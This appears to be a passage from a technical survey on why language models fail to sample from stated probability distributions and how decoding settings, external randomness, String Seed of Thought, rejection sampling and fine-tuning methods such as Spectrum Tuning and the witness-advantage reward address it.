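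They also say that the equation holds with or without a KL penalty. But a penalty changes the objective and pulls the ratio back towards that of the reference model, so it can oppose the drift. In practice, the penalty may be too weak, or training too short, for this to matter. In a test on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, concentrated on one region despite an added bonus for variety.

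Chance can also put one answer ahead of others that earn the same reward. Huang, Yan and colleagues show that an ideal update keeps the proportions among equally rewarded answers, but that real updates rely on a limited number of samples. In an extreme case, a model repeatedly draws ten answers and adopts their frequencies as its new probabilities. If it starts with a 70% probability of answering A and 30% of answering B, the average probability of A over many runs stays at 70%. But the chance that two answers from the same run differ falls by a tenth each round on average, from 42% to about 5% after 20 rounds. Eventually each run produces only one answer, which is A in 70% of runs and B in 30%. This resembles what happened in the test with 1s and 2s.

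Real updates are much smaller, so the process is slower. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, sampling noise still lowers a model's expected entropy, a measure of how spread out its answers are. This holds even if every answer receives a reward of −1, although such a reward would seem to penalize the most common answers most.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, reported that a small network learning to find routes through a graph kept losing variety in its output even after it reached 100% accuracy on its training problems. A KL penalty preserved variety but sometimes reduced accuracy.

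These experiments used small models and simple tasks, and reinforcement learning seems to do less harm in full post-training. It added only 0.03 to OLMo-2's error, after imitation and preference optimization had added 0.18. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty modestly reversed the narrowing from preference optimization.

### When concentration is useful

Developers have good reason to concentrate probability, because varying the reply to a question with one correct answer only adds mistakes. West and Potts found that models with higher scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on their tests of unpredictability. Post-training can also make token probabilities a less reliable measure of confidence.

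Lake, Choi and Durrett, in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, attribute most of the apparent drop in variety after post-training to two changes. Post-trained models leave out irrelevant and unhelpful material, and they write longer responses that combine information from several base-model responses. A user who reads one such response may see as many points of view as before, even though repeated responses are similar.

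This defence is stronger for some tasks than for others. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* distinguishes between removing wrong answers and losing variety among correct ones. Removing wrong answers accounted for nearly all the narrowing on some tasks, but most of the narrowing on others was lost variety among correct answers.

The defence doesn't apply to a 70/30 coin, because neither outcome is a mistake. Combining several views in one response also doesn't help a researcher who needs a separate answer from each simulated respondent.

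## Decoding settings and randomness supplied from outside

Users can change how the decoder draws from the token probabilities, although they can't undo a model's post-training. They can also supply outside randomness, for example by putting a random number in the prompt or letting the model run code. Changing the decoding settings helps only a little, but outside randomness can work very well if the target distribution is clear.

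### Temperature, top-k and top-p

At a temperature of $T$, the softmax formula becomes

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the logits by the temperature *T* reduces a gap of 14 between A and B to 14/*T*. Drawing A 70% of the time and B 30% requires a gap of 0.85, and so a temperature of about 16.5. Jang and colleagues note that the interface they used for GPT-4o allows a maximum of 2. At that setting the gap is still 7, and B appears about once in 1,100 draws.

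A temperature of 16.5 would not work even if the interface allowed it, because it also raises the probability of every invalid token. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 other tokens, each with a logit 30 below A's. At a temperature of 1, they almost never appear. At 16.5, each is 16% as likely as A, and there are so many of them that a valid answer appears only about once in 11,000 draws.

Temperature also never changes which token is more likely. When Arabi and colleagues described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 67.8%. A higher temperature would bring the probabilities of heads and tails closer together, but no temperature could make heads less likely than tails.

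Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k keeps only the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens, using as few as needed for their probabilities to add up to at least *p*. The decoder then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The table shows the effect of applying each setting separately to a model that gives four answers exactly the right probabilities.

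| Setting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, nothing removed | 60% | 25% | 12% | 3% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 76.5% | 17.8% | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| Temperature 2 | 43.2% | 27.9% | 19.3% | 9.7% |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 61.9% | 25.8% | 12.4% | 0% |
| Top-k of 2 | 70.6% | 29.4% | 0% | 0% |

With a top-p of 0.95, the first three answers already cover 97%, so D can never appear, however many draws the user makes.

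Recommended settings can therefore distort probabilities that a model has right. Gu and colleagues ran Qwen3 at the recommended temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 20. The temperature alone changes a correct 70/30 split to about 80/20. If each number from 1 to 100 were a single token, the top-k setting would leave only 20 of them. Only a temperature of 1 with no tokens removed preserves correct probabilities.

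### How much the settings help

Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0 to 2, top-p from 0.1 to 1, and top-k from 10 to 10,000 or switched off, changing one setting at a time. For uniform targets, the p-value stayed close to zero at every setting. For the normal distribution, the highest p-value was $7\times10^{-8}$, at a temperature of 1.8. The temperature tests kept the recommended top-p and top-k, which limit how far a high temperature can spread the answers, so a combination of settings might do somewhat better.

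They then raised the temperature to between 2.5 and 10. The answers still failed the tests, and the models often put them in the wrong format or returned enormous numbers.

Arabi and colleagues measured how much error such methods remove. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 100 targets from five families of distributions.

| Method | Median excess TV | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draws | 0.589 | |
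| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 19% |
| Best single temperature (2.76) | 0.514 | 13% |
| Random string added to the prompt | 0.546 | 7% |
| Invalid answers removed | 0.600 | −2% |

The 19% is the most that temperature could achieve here, because the researchers used the correct distribution to choose each temperature. A user who knew that distribution could draw from it directly. A string that stayed the same in every call did as well as the random string (0.542), so the random string's benefit did not come from its randomness.

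These figures come from one very small model, whose probabilities were often in the wrong order. GPT-4o has a different problem with the 70/30 draw, because it ranks the options correctly but makes the likelier one far too likely. A higher temperature could in principle correct that, but the available range is too small. Raising the temperature also helps little with survey answers. On 20 questions, Jang and colleagues found that raising GPT-4o's temperature to 1.5 lowered the total variation distance by 0.015, while varying the wording and order of options lowered it by 0.112.

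### Reasoning can settle the answer early

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of an answer $y$ is an average over all the reasoning texts $r$ that it might write:

$$P(y)=\sum_r P(r)\,P(y\mid r)$$

If the reasoning ends with "I'll pick 7", the final token is almost certain to be 7. The number was effectively drawn earlier, when it first emerged as the choice in the reasoning. To produce a 70/30 split between A and B, 70% of the reasoning texts would have to lead to A. Even if their wording varies a great deal from call to call, the split will be wrong if nearly all of them lead to the same answer.

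Gu and colleagues published a summary of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning as it chose a random digit. The summary mentions how a conventional random number generator would work, then gives 7 directly and describes the choice as random enough. Changing the temperature only for the final answer would not change a digit already chosen in the reasoning.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Xiao and colleagues asked models to flip biased coins after writing explanations of up to 500 words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct improved slightly with longer explanations. GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen2.5-72B showed no consistent improvement, and in some cases their errors grew.

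### Converting a supplied random number

Reasoning helps much more when the prompt supplies the randomness. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt and asked the model to use it to draw from a target distribution, which turns the task into a calculation with one correct result.

In one example, Qwen3-32B was given the number 0.6394 and had to choose from red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink and black. It divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal buckets, one per colour. The number falls in the fifth bucket, which runs from 4/7 to 5/7 (0.571 to 0.714), so the model chose purple. As a check, it multiplied 0.6394 by 7 to get 4.48 and rounded down to 4, which is also purple when counting from 0. The same method works for unequal probabilities if the buckets have different widths.

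A normal distribution has no separate options, so the model used the inverse-transform method. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Given a uniform random number $u$, the method finds the value with a share $u$ below it, then adjusts for the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$x=\mu+\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(u)$$

Qwen3-32B received a mean of −23, a standard deviation of 1, and a $u$ of 0.02501. It started from the fact that about 2.5% of the standard normal distribution lies below −1.96, made a small correction, and returned −24.9598, which is correct to four decimal places.

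The calculation requires a sufficiently capable model. The table shows p-values for Qwen3 models of different sizes, where anything above 0.05 is a pass.

| Parameters | Uniform digit | Standard normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 | nearly 0 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.0002 | nearly 0 |
| 4 billion | 0.23 | nearly 0 |
| 8 billion | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14 billion | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32 billion | 0.23 | 0.78 |

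The four largest models have the same p-value for digits, as we would expect if they all received the same random numbers and converted them correctly. So these models can carry out the textbook procedure that failed when GPT-4o had to make up its own random number.

Gu and colleagues also gave models the code of a pseudo-random number generator and a seed, the number that sets its starting point, and had them work through the code without running it. For random digits, Qwen3-8B matched the generator's output 97.5% of the time, and Qwen3-1.7B matched it 21.3% of the time. Models struggled with the normal distribution because each draw requires two random numbers, and calculating the second involves multiplying very large numbers. The method needs a different seed for each call. When the models chose their own seeds, they favoured certain ones and the bias returned.

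Working through a random number generator in text takes far more computation than running it as a program. Having the model convert a supplied random number into a choice is also wasteful when the target distribution is already known, because any program that can supply 0.6394 can also look up the matching colour. Using the model for this conversion makes more sense when it must first work out the options or their probabilities.

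### Running code

A model that can run code can call a random-number generator instead of imitating one, but the code can still return the same value every time. Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a Python environment and asked for random digits. The models wrote sensible code that called Python's random-number function without setting a seed, but the results were the same across sessions, possibly because the environment fixed the seed.

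A random number generator with a fixed seed always produces the same sequence. This is harmless in one long session, where each draw takes the next number. But if every request opens a new session, every draw takes the first number. Python's generator, for example, always starts with 0.6394 when its seed is 42, so a service that set this seed for every request would choose purple from the seven colours every time.

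Telling the models to seed the generator with the current time largely solved the problem. Gemini 3.0 Pro followed the instruction consistently, while Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the seeding line. Requests run at almost the same time can still get similar seeds and biased results. Gu and colleagues suggest a generator that runs outside the sessions and keeps its state between calls, which also avoids writing and running new code for each draw.

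### String Seed of Thought

A model without tools can still get randomness from its decoder. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) prompt the model to write a complex, random-looking string, calculate a choice from the whole string, and then answer. The model decides how to do the calculation.

One common method adds up the characters' numerical codes and takes the remainder after division. For example, the codes for the string "k7Q" are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243, though a real string should be longer. Dividing 243 by 10 leaves a remainder of 3. For a 70/30 target, remainders from 0 to 6 can stand for A and 7 to 9 for B, so the answer is A. Another method, the rolling hash, multiplies each code by a different power of some number before adding, so the order of the characters matters too. DeepSeek-R1 mostly used simple sums for equal probabilities and often used rolling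 hashes for unequal ones.

The string doesn't have to be perfectly random. Suppose each character independently has an 80% chance of an odd code, and an odd total means heads. With one character, heads comes up 80% of the time. With $n$ characters, the distance from a fair coin is

$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\times 0.6^n$$

Five characters give about 54/46, and 24 characters give almost exactly 50/50. Misaki and Akiba prove a more general bound for sums of independent characters. They also prove that a randomly chosen hash function can handle characters that depend on earlier ones, provided no character becomes too predictable.

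For the 70/30 draw, GPT-4o invented only numbers that meant A. The first digit of an invented number largely determines the choice, whereas changing any character in a string can change the result when its characters are summed. This difference helps explain why a string can work when an invented random number does not.

Misaki and Akiba tested five models with 100 calls per target and repeated each test ten times. The ordinary prompt also asked for reasoning, so reasoning alone can't explain the difference. The table shows the average total variation distance for a 30/70 coin and for a choice among nine options, where one option has a probability of 36% and the others have 8% each.

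| Model | Coin, ordinary prompt | Coin, string | Nine options, ordinary prompt | Nine options, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |
| Real generator | | 0.040 | | 0.128 |

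QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which write very long chains of reasoning, were about as accurate as a real random number generator. GPT-4o improved greatly but still had a clear bias.

The method also made DeepSeek-R1 harder to exploit at rock-paper-scissors. The model played 100 rounds against each of ten strong programs that look for patterns in an opponent's moves. Its average score was close to zero, the expected result of random play, while ordinary prompts led to losses.

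The results were much weaker for continuous values. For a uniform number between 0 and 1, the string reduced the largest gap between DeepSeek-R1's cumulative frequencies and those of the uniform distribution from 0.220 to 0.187. With 100 draws, a gap above about 0.134 fails a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level, so a typical sample would still fail.

Longer strings contain more randomness but make arithmetic mistakes more likely. On the nine-option target, DeepSeek-R1's error was 0.446 with 8 characters, 0.141 with 24 and 0.264 with 128. Small models often can't do the calculation. The method made Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B worse at flipping a fair coin but better with a 30/70 one.

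A model can also fail to use most of the randomness in its string. Of 1,000 strings that QwQ-32B wrote for a fair coin, 947 began with "7". In 50 responses, the model chose heads or tails from the first character alone. That character was 7 in 45 of them, and those 45 gave 43 tails and 2 heads. Misaki and Akiba say this is why the method raised QwQ-32B's error on the fair coin from 0.050 to 0.066. But that increase is small enough to be chance, and the flaw affected only about one response in twenty.

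For each draw, the model now has to write a string and a calculation instead of one token. The calculation must be written out because the model may otherwise make up a result without using the string. The calls are independent, so they can run in parallel. The decoder must still sample, because at a temperature of 0 the same prompt would keep producing the same string and answer.

A random string added to the prompt helps only if the model calculates something from it. Arabi and colleagues added random strings to prompts for a small model that had to answer immediately, and the strings made no difference. When Misaki and Akiba gave DeepSeek-R1 a fresh random string and let it reason, its draws improved.

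### Verbalized rejection sampling

Xiao and colleagues adapt rejection sampling, a standard statistical method that draws from a simple distribution and discards some of the draws. A program flips a fair coin and gives the model the result, along with descriptions of the fair coin and the target distribution. The model reasons, then accepts or rejects the flip. The program keeps accepted flips and flips again after each rejection.

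Let $P(x)$ be the target probability of a result and $Q(x)$ its probability under the fair coin. The model should accept the result with probability

$$A(x)=\frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)},\qquad M=\max_x\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

For a coin that should land on 1 70% of the time and on 0 30% of the time, $M$ is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The model should accept every 1 and 43% of the 0s. Out of 100 fair flips, that leaves 50 ones and about 21 zeros, which is the required 70/30 split.

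At first sight this only replaces one random choice with another, because the model still has to accept 43% of the zeros. But the fair coin does part of the work, and errors in the model's decisions matter less. If the model accepts a zero with probability $a$, the share of ones is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5a}=\frac{1}{1+a}$$

If $a$ is 30% instead of 43%, the share of ones is 77%, so a 13-point error in the decision becomes a 7-point error in the result. The method can't correct for a model that always makes the same decision about zeros. If the model rejects every zero, the result is all ones, and if it accepts every zero, the result is 50/50.

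The average total variation distance for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 0.20 with direct requests to 0.06, across 101 coins and four ways of describing them. A perfect sampler would score about 0.03 with the same 100 draws per coin. Errors also fell for GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, in most cases by more than half.

Some of the improvement came from the prompt. To remove the outside randomness, the researchers always proposed a 1 and compared the model's acceptance rate with the correct rate. The average error was 0.12. The model often calculated the acceptance probability wrongly by leaving out $M$. Making it include $M$ raised the error to 0.18, nearly as high as for direct requests, so the prompt's benefit seems partly accidental. The full method's error after the same correction was lower, at 0.07.

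Each accepted flip takes $M$ calls on average, which is 1.4 for a 70/30 coin and at most 2 for any coin. With more options, it can take far more calls. If the program proposes 100 options equally often and the target gives one of them a probability of 50%, $M$ is 50. Accuracy also falls on harder targets. Xiao and colleagues tested the number of ones in up to five flips, and with five flips the average error was 0.25, compared with 0.37 for direct requests.

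They agree that an ordinary random number generator is more efficient when one is available, and present their method as a way to study and improve sampling in natural language. The method is awkward as a practical tool because it requires a program that can flip a fair coin, and such a program can flip a 70/30 coin just as easily.

### When an outside generator is enough

If the options and their probabilities are known, a program should make the draw and give the model the result, so that the model only has to follow an instruction. For a quiz, the program can pick a letter at random, such as D, and tell the model to put the correct answer there. For descriptions of people, it can draw the height and coat colour before the model writes.

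If the probabilities are unknown, a program can draw from the ones the model writes out, but any mistakes in them remain.

A request to "name a random city" is harder because it doesn't specify a target distribution. Every city could be equally likely, or the chances could follow population. Once the user decides, a program with a database of cities can make the draw. Without a database, a random number is of limited use, because to convert 0.64 into a city, the model would need a complete list and have to find the city 64% of the way down. If it writes a short list of famous cities instead, no other city can be chosen.

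No database of options exists for requests such as story ideas, so the model has to supply the options itself. Misaki and Akiba ran DeepSeek-R1 on NoveltyBench, a benchmark that counts how many of eight responses to the same request are meaningfully different.

| Method | Different responses out of eight |
|---|---|
| Instruction to vary the answer | 4.70 |
| Same instruction, temperature raised from 0.6 to 1 | 5.57 |
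| Paraphrased requests | 5.63 |
| Tool that returns random numbers or strings | 5.72 |
| Random string in the prompt | 6.00 |
| String Seed of Thought | 6.19 |

Most of the improvement remains when the string comes from outside the model, so its source matters little. The tool did worse partly because DeepSeek-R1 often called it with the wrong name or inputs, a mistake newer models may make less often. With String Seed of Thought, the model usually wrote a list and used the string to choose from it. For creative requests, it more often built a template and used the string to fill in each part, which allows many more combinations.

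NoveltyBench rewards a model for giving different answers, whether or not it gives them with the right frequencies. A model that named the same eight European capitals every time would get full marks for variety on the city request.

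## Training models to match a target distribution

When a model cannot use an external random number generator to sample, its own probabilities have to be right. Several research groups have tried to correct those probabilities through further training.

### Why a reward for each answer is not enough

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores one answer at a time, and no such score can specifically reward a model for giving answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%. If one answer earns more than the other, the model maximizes its average reward by always giving that answer. If both earn the same, every split between them yields the same average reward.

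A KL penalty allows an optimum between always answering A and always answering B, but the trainer would have to set the rewards to suit the model's starting point. With a penalty weight of 0.05, a model that starts at 95% A would reach 70% A only if B's reward were about 0.10 higher than A's. A model that starts at 60% A would need A's reward to be slightly higher than B's.

Training therefore needs either the target distribution itself or a reward that depends on how often the model gives each answer.

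### Supervised training on the target probabilities

An early method came from Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*. With $q$ for the target and $p$ for the model, they minimised

$$L=-\sum_y q(y)\ln p(y)$$

This is the pretraining loss with the target probabilities in place of the frequencies in text, so it is lowest when $p=q$.

The researchers trained instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Before training, none of the models produced every number from 1 to 10 in 1,000 draws. After training, their draws were nearly uniform. For first names, the target was a sample of 200 names from US birth records. In 1,000 draws, the models produced between 129 and 225 different names before training and between 442 and 490 afterwards. Most of the names they returned were not among the 200.

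The effect also carried over to kinds of request left out of training. When the researchers trained each model on five of six kinds (names, countries, fruits, dates, numbers and occupations) and tested it on the sixth, all three models gave more varied answers.

A harder test was to write 1,000 short biographies of fictional people. The table compares the original Llama 2, a version trained on the six kinds of request, and a version trained on 210 sets of personal details with balanced genders, birth years and birthplaces.

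| Out of 1,000 biographies | Original | Simple requests | Balanced details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common first name | 284 | 32 | 14 |
| Most common birth year | 764 | 211 | 39 |
| Women | 966 | 762 | 487 |

Making a model's output more varied does not by itself make it match a particular target distribution. Training on simple requests made the biographies much more varied, but three quarters of the people in them were still women. The model produced an even gender split only after training on data that had one.

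Scores on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, hardly changed. But the method needs a list, or at least a sample, of valid outputs for every training prompt.

### Spectrum Tuning

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) used far more varied data, with over 90 tasks from more than 40 sources. The data include survey answers, draws from known distributions and poems in a fixed format. Each training example usually begins with a description of the source, followed by several outputs from that source in random order. The model predicts the outputs one after another, and only these outputs count towards the loss.

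To predict the first output well, the model has to spread its probability over everything that fits the description. For later outputs, it can also use earlier ones, such as the same person's answers to previous survey questions. The model trains on the data only once, because repeated training on the same draws may lead it to memorise them instead of learning their distribution.

Sorensen and colleagues trained the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on seven data sets not used in training. The trained models had a lower Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, about the same in 10 and a higher one in the remaining comparison. For draws from an urn of coloured balls, training reduced Gemma's divergence from 0.071 to 0.021. The ordinary instruction-tuned Gemma had a divergence of 0.185.

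The divergence understates the practical gain from training, because the researchers rescaled each model's probabilities to cover only the valid answers before calculating it. Base models assigned about half of their probability to valid answers, and the trained models assigned more than 90%.

The same training worked on instruction-tuned models. Their average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, matching that of models trained from the base version. So this training can reverse the concentration that ordinary post-training causes, at least in models of this size.

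Spectrum Tuning is closer to a replacement for ordinary post-training than an addition to it. Models trained this way scored about as well as base models on standard benchmarks and generally worse than instruction-tuned ones. On one set of open-ended chat prompts, the trained Gemma gave more usable and distinct responses than either the base or the instruction-tuned version. On another set it did no better than the base model, and it often ignored requirements such as a limit of five words.

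### Soft and hard targets

Baldelli and colleagues took 12 models that had already been through ordinary post-training and briefly fine-tuned them on random numbers, a method they call Calibration Fine-Tuning. The models had 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt names a distribution and its parameters and requests one number. They trained the models on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 others.

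The researchers compared two kinds of training target. A soft target gives the correct probability of every possible next token, calculated from the prefix tree. With a hard target, the model learns to imitate a single number drawn from the distribution.

A 70/30 draw shows how the two are related. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to A's logit is $p-0.7$ with a soft target. With a hard target it is $p-1$ when the draw is A and $p$ when the draw is B. As 70% of the draws are A, the average is

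$$0.7\,(p-1)+0.3\,p=p-0.7$$

Both methods therefore push the logit equally hard on average, but each hard target is much noisier. Baldelli and colleagues gave the hard-target models 16 fresh draws per prompt in each pass through the data, and about ten times as many total updates as the other models. When both methods had the same number of updates, the difference in error was not statistically significant.

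The table shows the Wasserstein-1 distance on the 12 new families, scaled by the spread of each target.

| Model | Original | Soft targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.332 | 0.154 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.104 | 0.120 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 | 0.149 | 0.112 |

Across all 12 models, and also including new parameters for familiar distribution families, the error fell by a median factor of two to four. For a normal distribution, a model that always returned the average would have an error of 0.24, and a perfect sampler with 1,000 draws would have an error of about 0.01. Several models did no better before training than if they had always given the same answer. The trained models are clearly better than that, but still much worse than a perfect sampler.

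The improvement doesn't depend on one prompt wording. Baldelli and colleagues reworded the prompt in four ways, and the trained models did better with their worst wording than the original model did with its best. They also tried the 2024 recipe on four models. On the random-number tests, it left a larger error in the token probabilities than their own recipe did, although it used seven times as many updates. On the 2024 benchmark, where neither recipe had trained the models on the task being tested, each recipe did better on two of the four models.

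### From random numbers to cities and quizzes

These models had been trained only on numbers, so requests in ordinary language are a demanding test of whether the training transfers. Baldelli and colleagues wrote 102 requests for a random city, animal, food and so on, and sent each one 100 times. With soft targets, the share of distinct answers rose from 11% to 49% for Qwen3-14B and from 6% to 40% for Gemma 3 27B. It rose significantly for eight of the 12 models and fell for Qwen3-0.6B and both Llama models.

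Training can make a model's answers more varied without making them match the target distribution. When asked for a random weekday, the original Qwen3-14B put about 80% of its probability on Wednesday. Training lowered this to roughly 40%, still far above an equal share.

Increasing variety can also lower quality. After training, eight models improved on a NoveltyBench score that combines the two. But GPT-OSS-20B's combined score fell from 3.8 to 2.2 with soft targets, even though the model gave more distinct responses after training.

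Results were mixed on the quiz test, in which the model should spread correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. With soft targets, Qwen3-14B's total variation distance from an even spread fell from 0.28 to 0.18, but Llama 3.2 3B's rose from 0.07 to 0.19. Soft-target training also made seven models produce fewer properly formatted questions, and two of the smallest produced none.

The clearest decline was in arithmetic, where scores on grade-school maths problems fell substantially. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may discourage models from writing out their working. For most models, the original version still had the highest combined score across five benchmarks. Some larger models, including Qwen3-14B, had higher combined scores after training, though each benchmark had only 100 questions.

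The training does not seem to flatten the models' probabilities everywhere. After training on soft targets, 11 of the 12 models predicted ordinary text at least as well as before.

### Why a score for the whole group cancels out

Arabi and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own answers, so a program only has to count them. They chose GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference, called the advantage, determines whether training makes an answer more or less likely.

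Scoring the whole group of answers on how well it matches the target provides no training signal if every answer receives that score as its reward and the advantage is the reward minus the group average. Suppose the model simulates ten flips of a coin that should give A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it produces nine As and one B. The total variation distance from the target is 0.2, so every answer gets a reward of −0.2. The average is also −0.2, so every advantage is zero. In a pilot run, the gradient was zero at every step.

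Arabi and colleagues tried to make the idea work by splitting 256 answers into four subgroups of 64 and comparing the subgroups' scores. The advantages were no longer zero, but A and B answers in the same subgroup still got the same credit. Excluding one family of training targets, the median total variation distance was 0.55 both before and after training.

The repaired score also has the wrong optimum for some targets, because it measures the error of 64 draws rather than of the model's probabilities. For example, if a target has one outcome at 90% and 64 rare outcomes that share the other 10%, a model that always gives the common outcome has a TV of 0.100. A perfect sampler has an expected TV of 0.106 because of sampling noise, so the collapsed model scores better on average.

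### A reward that depends on the other answers

Their solution starts from the squared distance between the model's distribution and the target:

$$D=\sum_x\bigl(p(x)-q(x)\bigr)^2$$

Training changes the model's weights $\theta$, and the gradient of $D$ is

$$\nabla_\theta D=2\sum_x\bigl(p(x)-q(x)\bigr)\nabla_\theta p(x)$$

Reinforcement learning with a reward of $r(x)$ moves the weights along $\sum_x r(x)\,\nabla_\theta p(x)$. The two directions are exactly opposite, so that training reduces $D$, if the reward is

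$$r(x)=2\bigl(q(x)-p(x)\bigr)$$

The model earns a positive reward for an answer it gives too rarely and a negative reward for one it gives too often. Arabi and colleagues call this reward the witness advantage, after the "witness function" in statistics, which shows where two distributions differ.

$p(x)$ is unknown, so the trainer estimates it as the share of the other answers in the group that are also $x$. Counting the answer itself would inflate the estimate for every answer, especially rare ones, and the reward would then push the model towards fewer outcomes.

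In the group with nine As and one B, each A matches eight of the other nine answers, and the B matches none.

| Answer | Share among the other nine | Reward | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each A | 8/9 | 2(0.7 − 0.889) = −0.38 | −0.10 |
| The B | 0 | 2(0.3 − 0) = 0.60 | 0.88 |

GRPO subtracts the average reward, −0.28, from each reward, so the single B gets a large positive update and each A a small negative one. Subtracting the average also slightly biases the model towards a more concentrated distribution. The effect is negligible in groups of 64, where a 70/30 coin would settle at about 70.3/29.7.

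A model that has collapsed completely onto one answer is harder to train this way. If all ten answers are A, each earns −0.6, which is also the average, so the advantages are zero again. GPT-4o answered A 200 times in a row, so this method would give it almost nothing to learn from. Supervised training can still raise the probability of B, because B appears in the loss even if the model never produces it.

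The size of the reward matters as well as its sign. Arabi and colleagues also trained with a reward of +1 for answers that were too rare and −1 for those that were too common. This worked about as well as the full reward on most targets but failed on Zipf distributions, which have many rare outcomes. The median TV on those ended at 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full reward. In a group of 64 answers, an outcome with a target of 0.1% is too rare if no other answer matches it and too common if even one does, so the sign carries no information about its exact target.

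### Results on familiar and new distributions

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for about an hour on one GPU, using 80 targets from five families. They compared the result with that of supervised training on the same targets. The first three rows show the median excess TV, and the first two leave out the Zipf targets. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

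| Test | Original | Supervised | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| New parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

Supervised training fitted the familiar families better but badly damaged the model's other abilities. Arabi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair. Their supervised run used a learning rate five times as high, had no penalty for moving away from the original model, and was not tuned to preserve other abilities. In 2024, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues adjusted fewer than 0.1% of the parameters for at most 50 steps and saw little change in chat ability. The damage may therefore come more from the training settings than from the loss.

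The evidence is weakest for distribution families not used in training. Training removed 36% of the excess error on these families, but the reduction varied widely among them. The excess error fell from 0.61 to 0.14 for the logarithmic series, whose shape resembles that of a training family, but did not fall for the number of empty boxes when balls land in boxes at random.

Two further results cast doubt on whether the model learned to follow stated distributions in general. Training on a single geometric target removed 33% of the error on the new families, although that model largely ignored the parameter in the prompt. Training with the subgroup score, which had failed on the training targets, removed 25% to 31%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general shift in the model's outputs, for example towards smaller numbers.

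The prompts for new families also listed the valid outcomes. About three quarters of the improvement remained when the researchers removed the list. But in an earlier format that had no list, training barely reduced the error on one new family, from 0.625 to 0.614. The share of valid answers fell from 64% to 40%.

### Opinion questions and open-ended text

Arabi and colleagues also trained the model on urn draws and international opinion questions. These prompts state the percentage for each answer, so they test whether the model can follow a stated distribution rather than whether it knows what people think. The table shows the median excess TV, with a larger untrained model for comparison.

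| Test | Original | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| New urn draws | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| New opinion questions | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Book preferences (not in training) | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Urns and opinions without percentages | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The last row is the most relevant to simulated surveys, because the model has to work out the distribution from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country. The result is encouraging, although it combines a task that requires calculation with one that requires knowledge. This run also lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points. Training on survey results, as in the fine-tuning studies on polls, addresses the knowledge more directly.

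In another task, the prompt names a parent and its children, and the model must construct a random pair of siblings itself. Training removed 35% to 39% of the excess error. In 500 draws, the model typically produced 93% of the 28 possible pairs, up from 71% before training.

The witness advantage is harder to use for stories or jokes because it counts exact matches. Two versions of the same joke would count as different outcomes, and every answer in a group of long texts would usually be unique. Arabi and colleagues propose replacing exact matches with a measure of similarity and describing the target through example responses, but they have not tested this. Spectrum Tuning can already train models on example texts, but its open-ended tests measured whether responses were valid and different from one another, not whether each kind appeared as often as it should.

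The largest model in these four studies has 27 billion parameters, and the witness advantage has been tried only on a model with 1.5 billion.
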